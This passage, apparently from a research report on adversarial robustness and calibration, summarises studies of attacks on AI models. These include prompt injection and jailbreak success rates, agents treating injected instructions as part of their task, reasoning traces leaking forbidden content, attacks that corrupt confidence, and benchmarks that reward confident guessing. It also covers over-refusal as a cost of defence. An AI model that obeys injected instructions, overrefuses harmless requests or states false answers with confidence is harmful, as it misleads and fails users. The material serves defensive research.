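| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

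The table shows that each defended program could still lose often to an opponent trained against it. The transformer also lost 2.5% of games, at 512 visits, to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. The table can't be used to rank the defences because its rows use different adversaries.

Both kinds of adversarial training worked well against the attacks they covered. After nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier adversary. But most of the new attacks that succeeded were variations on the ring attack, with differences that people find subtle and can easily handle. KataGo had learned to avoid particular rings but not ring attacks in general.

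The defences also made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits needed less than 5% of the defender's training computation, but it won only 4% at 4,096 visits. The 42% win rate at 65,536 visits came from a different adversary, which used 26% of the defender's computation.

Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. In their nine-round procedure, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. This training is separate from the work of making KataGo stronger against ordinary opponents, which had not removed the weakness.

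### Larger language models

Language models allow a more controlled test, because developers release the same design in several sizes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned models from two families into text classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam and deciding whether a film review was positive. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

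Their attack success rate counts only inputs that a model classified correctly before the attack, so

robust accuracy = standard accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

On film reviews, the smallest Pythia model had about 86% standard accuracy, but a gradient-based attack succeeded almost every time, so its robust accuracy was close to zero. The largest model had about 96% standard accuracy, and the attack succeeded less than 20% of the time, so its robust accuracy under that attack was at least 76%.

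Other tasks did not follow this pattern. On spam detection, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about a fiftieth of its size. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, standard accuracy rose from 87.6% for the smallest Pythia model to 96.0% for the largest, but robustness did not improve. Larger Qwen2.5 models were more robust on film reviews but not on spam. None of these classifiers had trained on attacked examples.

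Adversarial training improved robustness more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds lowered it to below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given rate but more total computation, because each round required more.

Larger models also held up better when the attack changed. The models had trained on attacks that altered the end of the text. When the attack altered text slightly earlier, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less. When it altered the beginning, no model was reliably protected. As in Go, adversarial training protected models much better against familiar attacks than against new ones.

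Howe and colleagues then asked what happens when both sides spend more. Let D be the computation spent on adversarial training, and A the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results for each model lay near a straight line, which means that

A = c·Dˢ

where c and s are constants for that model. In the spam task, s was below 1 for every size. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling D would multiply A by only 1.4. An attacker who also doubled their spending would then have more than they needed, and would succeed more than 2% of the time.

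Larger models took more resources to attack when the same resources went into defending them. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more resources than defending it. This prediction goes beyond the models tested, and it applies to models whose developers use adversarial training as the models grow.

### More time to reason

Some language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more steps without retraining them. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this extra computation makes o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. Neither model had adversarial training for the tasks in the study.

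On tasks with a clear correct answer, more reasoning usually lowered the success rate of attacks, often almost to zero. These tasks included arithmetic problems and questions that the model answered from a web page containing an attacker's instructions. With more reasoning, a version of o1 that could interpret images also became more accurate on both clean and adversarially altered photographs.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview directly, at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. When Zaremba and colleagues reused successful attacks at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The success rates of these reused attacks were almost equal at the three highest levels.

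This is good evidence for the one-objective view, since the same change improves ordinary performance and needs no knowledge of the attack. But the benefit depends on the model having a clear standard for a correct answer. Zaremba and colleagues found little evidence that extra reasoning helped with requests that might or might not violate a safety policy. Attackers could often get relevant information through requests that did not clearly break the rules, and human judges disagreed about whether some answers were harmful. A similar problem arises when a change to an image alters its true label.

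*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 12 openly available models, raising the limit on reasoning from 100 tokens, or text fragments, to 16,000. One model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to about 75%. It had been explicitly told to ignore such instructions, so the extra reasoning helped it apply a rule it already had. For harmful requests, more reasoning again made little difference.

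The result reversed when Wu and colleagues assumed that an attacker could read the reasoning as well as the answer. They counted a failure whenever the reasoning contained forbidden material, even if the answer did not. By this standard, the robustness of a model called R1-Qwen-14B to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20%. If each of L tokens has at least a probability p of revealing something forbidden, the chance of at least one failure is

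at least 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p = 0.0001, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The danger depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a secret has it as soon as they read it in the model's reasoning, but an injected instruction does no harm there unless the model also acts on it.

Extra reasoning also does not replace robust training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning improves robustness more in models that are already robust. It can even make a model slightly easier to attack. According to a second-hand account in HackerNoon, Anthropic found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in one benchmark succeeded 21.7% of the time with extended reasoning and 14.8% without it.

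### Capability as a guide to resistance

Models from different developers differ in training as well as capability, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of capability. Such a comparison can still show whether someone choosing a model could use general benchmark scores to predict how well it resists attack.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), one of the newest comparisons, tested 19 language models on computer tasks such as fixing software, with malicious instructions planted in material the models would read. In 26,220 runs without added defences, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across models.

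Nguyen and colleagues plotted attack success against scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 16 of these models. The correlation was −0.28, so stronger models were slightly harder to attack, but MMLU-Pro scores account for only about 8% of the variation in attack success. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.7 and +0.25.

Even this weak relation may be overstated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating its score as evidence of robustness. Success on the benchmark's own tasks is no better a guide, with a correlation with attack success of only about 0.07 across the 18 models with published results.

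A single score can mislead, as the results for two models show. GPT-5 completed 94.3% of its tasks under attack but also obeyed the attacker in 26.3% of runs, often because it treated the injected instructions as part of the job. A user who checked only the finished work might notice nothing wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed the attacker in only 8.4% of runs, but its task completion rate fell from 75.0% to 52.6%, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt its work would have had some success.

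An earlier competition with stronger attackers gave a similar correlation. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between a model's attack success rate and its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was −0.31, which is not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on those questions, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

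The competition also provides evidence on whether inputs that fool a more robust model fool weaker ones too, as Gilmer and colleagues' argument about error volume requires. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had fooled Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each. None of the attacks they had selected from successes against Qwen3 VL 235B, a much less robust model, worked on Opus. Many, but not all, inputs that fool the most robust model therefore fool weaker ones, while the reverse is rare.

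Capability and robustness are also weakly correlated outside prompt injection. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute reported that capability explained about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. *AgentPerturb* (2026) compared ten models under controlled disturbances rather than attacks designed to find failures. More capable models tended to lose less of their score, but on one benchmark, one version of DeepSeek V4 lost more than ten times as much as another that was almost equally capable.

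Davies attributes most of the recent improvement to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations. Anthropic's tests of a browser-based assistant, reported by VentureBeat in 2026, support this. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5%. Adding safeguards to Opus 4.8 thus reduced successful attacks much more than moving from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8 did.

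A more capable successor may also be little harder to fool. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 20.8% against GPT-5.5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5. Developers' choices about training and safeguards probably explain more of the tenfold difference between Claude and the GPT models than general capability does. These choices may also explain part of the weak correlation across models, since developers who can afford to train the most capable models can also spend more on protecting them.

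### What protection costs in ordinary use

A language model could resist every jailbreak by refusing every request, but it would be useless. Refusing a harmless request is therefore an error on an ordinary input, like mislabelling an unaltered photograph. Even a low rate of such errors can affect many people, because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. If a service receives 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one and refuses 1% of the harmless ones, it will turn away ten harmless requests for each harmful one it receives.

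Wu and colleagues measured resistance to harmful requests as the share that a model refused. A model could improve this score by recognising harm more accurately or by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Only a second test, with harmless requests, can distinguish the two.

Some ways of increasing robustness reduce accuracy little or not at all. Howe and colleagues found that adversarial training usually maintained or improved accuracy on unattacked text, unlike most adversarial training of image classifiers. They trained on a mix of clean and attacked examples, and several of their tasks were easy enough for even small models to do well. Extra reasoning also improves ordinary performance, though it requires more computation per answer.

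Defences against prompt injection had less predictable effects. Nguyen and colleagues tested them on five models, using attacks and tasks chosen because the models were especially vulnerable. Explicit warnings about injected instructions reduced average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%. The share of tasks completed rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma-3-12B. Labelling the source of each piece of text also reduced attack success in all five models, but lowered task completion by 18.3 points for Gemma-3-12B and 3.6 points for GPT-4o-mini.

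All these runs took place under attack, so a model may have completed more tasks only because the attacker no longer diverted it. The results for Gemma-3-12B are more informative because it completed fewer tasks even though it followed the attacker's instructions less often. They do not show how much either defence would reduce task completion when there is no attack.

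## Low confidence on errors and what calibration measures

When two models make the same mistakes, Goodfellow prefers the one with lower confidence in them. Standard and robust accuracy do not measure this difference. A low-confidence answer can go to a person or another system for checking, whereas a confident mistake looks like a correct answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) make a similar point about language models in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one reports low confidence in its wrong answers.

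A classifier usually computes a score for each class, then converts the scores with the softmax function into positive numbers that add up to 1. The classifier's confidence is the largest of these numbers. Nothing in the calculation makes this number match how often the model is right, even though it looks like a probability.

### Calibration, the Brier score and ranking

A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and the same holds at every other level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

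P( answer is correct | confidence = p ) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

The probability is over inputs from a fixed distribution, normally the one that supplies the training and test data. To measure how far a model is from this ideal, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

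ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · | accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m |

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total.

The Brier score instead compares each answer's confidence cᵢ with its outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a model minimises its expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. But even a calibrated model has an expected penalty of p(1 − p) for an answer with confidence p, so the score also depends on how well the model separates answers that are probably right from doubtful ones.

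The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures only how well confidence separates correct answers from errors. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart, and 1 means that every error has lower confidence than every correct answer.

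### A calibrated model whose mistakes are all confident

Suppose three models classify the same 10,000 inputs and make the same 1,000 errors, but differ in confidence:

- Model A gives every answer 90% confidence.
- Model B gives 98% confidence to 8,000 answers, of which 160 are wrong, and 58% to the other 2,000, of which 840 are wrong.
- Model C gives 60% confidence to every correct answer and 30% to every error.

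| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.064 | 0.153 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Highest confidence on an error | 90% | 98% | 30% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Model C has the worst calibration and the worst Brier score, yet discarding its answers below 50% confidence would remove every error and keep every correct answer.

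A developer could also repair model C's calibration by relabelling 60% as 100% and 30% as 0%, but no relabelling could separate model A's errors from its correct answers, because they all have the same confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration because it does not show whether the confidence numbers are meaningful, but the ranking that AUROC measures matters more for catching errors.

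Suppose someone uses a test set attack, sending only unaltered inputs that model A gets wrong. Model A is now wrong every time, with 90% confidence. Its ECE rises from 0 to 0.90 and its Brier score from 0.09 to 0.81, although the model has not changed.

Model B is better than model A on ordinary data, but it makes 160 errors with 98% confidence. An attacker can choose from these errors, which are more convincing than any of model A's. Calibration requires such errors, because model B would be underconfident if it were right on all 8,000 answers to which it gives 98% confidence. A calibrated model that gives 99% confidence to its answers on a million ordinary inputs is wrong on about 10,000 of them.

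Calibration on ordinary data therefore guarantees nothing once an attacker chooses the inputs. If the attacker chooses a fraction a of model A's inputs so that the model gets them all wrong, and the rest are ordinary, the model's accuracy is 0.9 × (1 − a), or 81% when a is 10%. The developer could restore calibration by lowering the model's confidence to 81%, but only until the attacker changed that fraction.

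Other averages over ordinary data have the same weakness. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. It measures the gap at the worst confidence level, not the error on the worst input, and it is also zero for model A. Model C's perfect ranking applies only to these 10,000 inputs, so the model could still make a confident mistake on an altered image.

### Overconfidence in more accurate networks

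Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that image networks had become more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%, while a more accurate 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53% because its confidence was well above its accuracy. Making a ResNet deeper or wider could reduce its classification error while increasing its ECE.

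They suggest this happens because the usual training loss depends on confidence as well as correctness. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further by becoming more confident. In one stretch of training, the 110-layer network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities fitted the test data less well.

A simple correction called temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, T, before the softmax. Developers choose T using held-out data. For the 110-layer network, this reduced ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Dividing every score by the same positive number does not change which is largest, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same, and any altered image that fooled the network before still fools it. The held-out data comes from the ordinary distribution, so the correction is reliable only for inputs from that distribution.

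Changing a model's confidence can make it look more robust than it is. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that text classifiers with extremely high or low confidence appeared to resist attacks better because the extreme values disrupted the attacker's search. Some of these models differed from the original only in temperature, so they gave the same answer as the original to every input and made the same errors.

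### Confidence after adversarial training

Adversarial training tends to lower a network's confidence as well as change its answers. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. They measured overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong answers. The robust networks were less overconfident, even on unaltered images, but also generally less confident in their correct answers.

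On unaltered CIFAR images, the ordinary and robust networks were about equally good at giving errors lower confidence than correct answers. Under PGD, the ordinary networks became more confident when wrong than when right, while the robust networks' confidence still helped identify errors. Under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, the two groups were again about equally good at giving errors lower confidence.

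Grabinski and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarially trained networks overfit the kind of attack used in training. The way the attacks work may also explain part of the difference. Square Attack stops when the label changes, which probably leaves the image close to the decision boundary, where confidence is usually low. PGD keeps raising the loss, which pushes the network towards confident errors.

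Lower confidence on errors does not imply better calibration. Grabinski and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.67 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. The value for ordinary networks cannot be an ECE in the usual sense. A network that is right 95% of the time and overconfident at every level has an ECE of at most 0.05, because confidence cannot exceed 100%.

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, found the opposite for two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. Calibration error on unaltered images was 3.06% after ordinary training and 20.69% after adversarial training. Grabinski and colleagues themselves caution that robust networks are not always better calibrated, especially on unaltered images. Their finding about confidence on wrong answers is more reliable.

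### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can also make a model's confidence misleading without changing any of its answers. The attack in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) calculates how each pixel affects the network's confidence in its current answer. It then changes the pixels to lower confidence if the answer is correct and raise it if the answer is wrong. Whenever a change would alter the answer, the attack halves the size of the change and tries again.

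The attack changed each pixel by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 radius. Small changes are enough because the image does not have to cross a decision boundary. In a black-box test on ImageNet, the attack used ten other networks to design the changes for a ResNet50. The ResNet50's accuracy stayed at 76.01%, but its Brier score rose from 0.336 to 0.652. This version of the score sums the squared errors for all classes, so it can be as high as 2.

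An attack under the same limit had full access to another network, EfficientNetB0. After the attack, almost all of the most confident 20% of the network's answers were wrong. The network mislabelled about 22% of the images both before and after the attack, so the attack had moved most of its errors to the top of the confidence ranking.

Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves loans only when its model is highly confident. An attacker could raise the model's confidence in applicants who will default, and a check on overall accuracy would not detect this. The attack requires the true answers, or another model that can predict them well, but attacks with simpler aims may not. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes a medical system that uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data is sufficient for a diagnosis.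 Someone could disrupt it by raising the uncertainty for every patient, without knowing any diagnosis.

Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection. But the network they tested was trained with AdvProp, which is meant mainly to improve ordinary accuracy, so their result is weak evidence about training designed for robustness.

Emde and colleagues provide a more relevant comparison. They ran several attacks that changed confidence but not the answers, with a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet. The table gives calibration error as a percentage, using bins with equal numbers of answers.

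| Network and training | No attack | Lower confidence in the true label | Lower confidence in the network's answer | Raise confidence in the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 3.06 | 18.79 | 11.87 | 5.19 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 20.69 | 23.51 | 25.59 | 11.92 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 3.70 | 47.23 | 25.17 | 23.72 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 9.03 | 11.62 | 13.54 | 0.91 |

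On ImageNet, adversarial training greatly limited the damage. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's calibration changed less under attack, but its calibration error was higher than the ordinary network's in every column. Raising the adversarially trained network's confidence improved its calibration, which shows that much of this error was underconfidence. An adversarially trained network can therefore have stable confidence that poorly matches its accuracy.

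### Guaranteed limits on calibration under attack

These attacks show only that calibration can get at least this much worse. To bound how much worse it can get, Emde and colleagues use certificates, which are mathematical guarantees about every change within a given radius. They start with Gaussian smoothing, which combines a network's answers to many noisy copies of an image. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, smoothing gives an ℓ2 radius within which the answer cannot change, and lower and upper limits lᵢ and uᵢ on the confidence.

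Because the attacker cannot change which answers are correct, the worst Brier score has a simple formula. The attacker does the most damage by pushing confidence to its lower limit on correct answers and its upper limit on errors:

worst Brier score = (1/N) [ Σ over correct answers (1 − lᵢ)² + Σ over errors uᵢ² ]

For example, if an attacker could move model A's confidence anywhere between 80% and 95%, the model's worst score would be 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.95² = 0.126, compared with 0.090 without an attack.

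The worst ECE is harder to calculate because a small change in confidence can move an answer into another bin. Emde and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem and solve it approximately. The search may miss the worst combination, so the resulting "approximate certified calibration error" is an estimate, unlike the Brier bound, which is proven.

They then trained smoothed networks on images altered to damage calibration. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 1, they compared the networks with the highest certified accuracy, between 35% and 38%. The approximate worst calibration error was 56.36% with standard adversarial training and 47.08% with the best version of the new training. The certified Brier score improved from 0.36 to 0.25. On ImageNet, the gains were only 1 to 2%.

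These limits apply only to inputs for which the smoothed network can guarantee its answer. They also assume that the starting inputs are a representative sample, an assumption Goodfellow criticises in robust accuracy. An attacker who keeps submitting an unaltered input that model A gets wrong stays within any certified radius. The limit on confidence for that input still holds, but the average over all inputs no longer describes the inputs the model receives.

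### Whether language models know when they are wrong

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in several ways, such as calculating it from the probabilities the model gives to each piece of text or asking the model for a percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that one of these can be well calibrated when the other is not, and users normally see only the text.

In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models to give the probability that their answers were correct. Across all the question sets, the models averaged 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on difficult logic questions and underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

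A small model's stated confidence may provide almost no useful information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right.

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, words at particular places in well-known books, and facts the models could not have known. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest score, 0.367.

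Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options with 25% confidence. This alone doesn't prove they were poorly calibrated. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. However, a calibrated model's expected score never exceeds 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score is strong evidence of miscalibration.

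ffrench-Constant and colleagues also conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, but its Brier score equals that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. The Brier score also combines accuracy with calibration, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. The difference between the two leading models is therefore weak evidence that accuracy and calibration diverge.

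Larger models generally had lower Brier scores than smaller ones from the same generation. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high one. Some of these improvements may come from greater accuracy. Newer models were not always better, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models.

Michael and colleagues make a clearer comparison using LifeEval, a test in which models guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they have already reached. The models also give the probability that the guess is within a stated number of years, and the true probability comes from US life tables. Five models marketed as reasoning models scored 54.2% on average and six chat models scored 52.8%, but the average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. Calibration can therefore differ greatly between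 models with almost equal scores. The two groups contain different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

Training can also improve accuracy while harming calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report as evidence that this can happen when developers train a model to follow instructions and satisfy human raters. Most benchmarks also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed developers' reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. It is therefore hard to tell from these reports whether calibration is keeping pace with accuracy in the newest models.

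None of these language-model tests included an attacker, but the results suggest that one could easily exploit a model's confidence by choosing hard questions, where errors are more common and stated confidence is more likely to be too high. On the hardest LifeEval questions, where the guess had to be within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%.

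## Refusing to answer as a defence

Low confidence prevents harm only if the system acts on it, usually by abstaining when confidence falls below a set threshold. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) traces research on such "selective" classifiers back to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Researchers usually credit Chow with the threshold rule as well.

### When an answer is worth the risk

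Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)·c

This is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). To place the break-even point at a chosen threshold t, set the penalty c to t/(1 − t). The average then simplifies to

(p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it.

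At a threshold of t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so the model should give it. An answer with a 70% chance earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering earns 0 on average, the same as abstaining. The threshold therefore reflects how bad a mistake is. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right.

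The rule assumes that p is the true chance of being right, so an overconfident model will answer many questions on which it should abstain.

### Language-model tests that reward guessing

Most language-model tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which in effect sets the threshold at zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

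Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why language models state falsehoods so confidently. Some errors are almost inevitable after a model's initial training on text. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but it would then score lower on most tests. When the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

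They propose printing the threshold rule in the instructions for each question, for instance that the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because mistakes lose points and "I don't know" scores zero. The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two thirds. With the correct penalty, a blind guess among four options would lose 2 points on average, compared with a gain of 0.25 under the usual grading.

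Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the main tests that developers already compete on, because a few separate tests for invented facts cannot outweigh many that reward guessing. They also want each test's instructions to state the threshold. If the penalty is hidden, the best-scoring model depends on how harsh the penalty is, since a harsh one favours models that answer less often. If the threshold is stated, a single model can adjust its behaviour and score best at every threshold. Evaluators can check whether it does so by comparing its right and wrong answers at different thresholds, without asking it to give its confidence as a percentage. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would pass this check.

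The proposal gives developers a reason to train models that abstain when unsure. It does not involve an attacker, and the average score still depends on which questions the test contains.

### The risk-coverage curve

A threshold set in advance gives one balance between answers and mistakes. To compare models over all thresholds, researchers use two quantities. For a threshold τ,

coverage = inputs with confidence of at least τ / all inputs

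risk = wrong answers among those inputs / inputs with confidence of at least τ

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the confidence threshold τ changes. Raising τ never increases coverage, and it lowers risk only if the model tends to be less confident in its errors than in its correct answers.

The three hypothetical models used earlier to explain calibration each make 1,000 errors on 10,000 inputs, but their curves differ. The last column gives the average score per input when each mistake deducts 3 points.

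| Model | Threshold | Coverage | Risk | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | None | 100% | 10% | 0.60 |
| A | 75% | 100% | 10% | 0.60 |
| B | 75% | 80% | 2% | 0.74 |
| C | 75% | 0% | – | 0 |
| C | 50% | 90% | 0% | 0.90 |

Abstaining doesn't improve model A's score, because model A gives every answer the same confidence, but it does improve model B's. Model C scores best with a confidence threshold of 50%, but at 75% it would answer nothing. The curve depends only on how a model ranks its answers by confidence, while the threshold rule also needs that confidence to be calibrated.

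Like accuracy, the risk-coverage curve describes performance on inputs from one distribution. Under Galil and El-Yaniv's attack on confidence, a network's risk at 20% coverage rose to almost 100%, while its risk at full coverage stayed the same. Testing abstention as a defence therefore requires an attacker who looks for inputs that the model will answer wrongly with high confidence.

### A contest over birds and bicycles

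*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a public contest between attackers and defenders, which Goodfellow helped organise. Defenders would submit a model that labels an image "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. The aim was a model that never makes a confident mistake.

Attackers would get the model's parameters and all its code, and could submit any image, not just a slightly altered test photograph. At least three people would judge each image. To count, it would have to show a whole, real bird or bicycle that filled at least half the picture, and every judge would have to be sure which one it was. The defence would lose if the model gave the other label, but the model could abstain on an attacker's image without penalty.

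To stop defenders from submitting a model that always abstains, the organisers required 80% accuracy on a private set of ordinary images. The proposal is inconsistent about whether a model could mislabel the remaining fifth or had to answer 80% of the images without a single mistake. The difference would probably have mattered little, because attackers could also submit ordinary photographs, and one confident mistake on any of them would have defeated the model.

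The first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days, with a prize on offer for breaking it, would win half of the prize money, and successful attackers would receive the rest. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose an easy task. People can label almost any clear image of a bird or bicycle. Ordinary networks can already reach perfect accuracy on a normal test set, so standard accuracy would not have distinguished the entries.

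This standard is stricter than robust accuracy, which allows failures on some inputs and limits the size of the change to each input. It is more lenient in one respect, because a model could reject every image that looked at all unusual. Even a winning model might have contained errors that nobody found in 90 days, so the value of the result would have depended on how many skilled people had tried to find them.

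The organisers began with a warm-up that used three fixed attacks, two that changed pixels slightly and one that rotated and shifted the image. The project's GitHub page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, reports that one baseline network at 80% coverage had an accuracy of 98.8% on the easiest test and 2.5% on the hardest. Success in the warm-up would not have meant much, however. Brown and colleagues showed that adding random noise to the image and rounding the model's outputs to 0 or 1 stopped both pixel attacks by removing the signals they relied on.

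By April 2020, according to a copy of the project's page on Ecosyste.ms, Qin and colleagues had claimed to have solved the warm-up, and the organisers were checking the claim and preparing the full contest. The project's code last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*. The full contest probably never opened, so nobody has tested whether a model could meet its standard in the way the organisers intended.

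### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that, if computing time doesn't matter, a model that only has to detect altered images can withstand alterations at most twice as large as one that has to label them correctly. Many researchers have assumed that detection is easier, because the model only has to notice that something is wrong.

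Tramèr uses the term "detector" for a classifier that may abstain. A detector is robust on a clean input x at radius ε if it labels x correctly and, for every change to x of size up to ε, either gives the right label or abstains. Abstaining on x itself counts as a failure, so a detector that rejects everything is not robust.

Given such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that always answers. It first runs the detector on the input x̂. If the detector gives a label, the classifier outputs that label. If the detector abstains, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the detector's label for that input.

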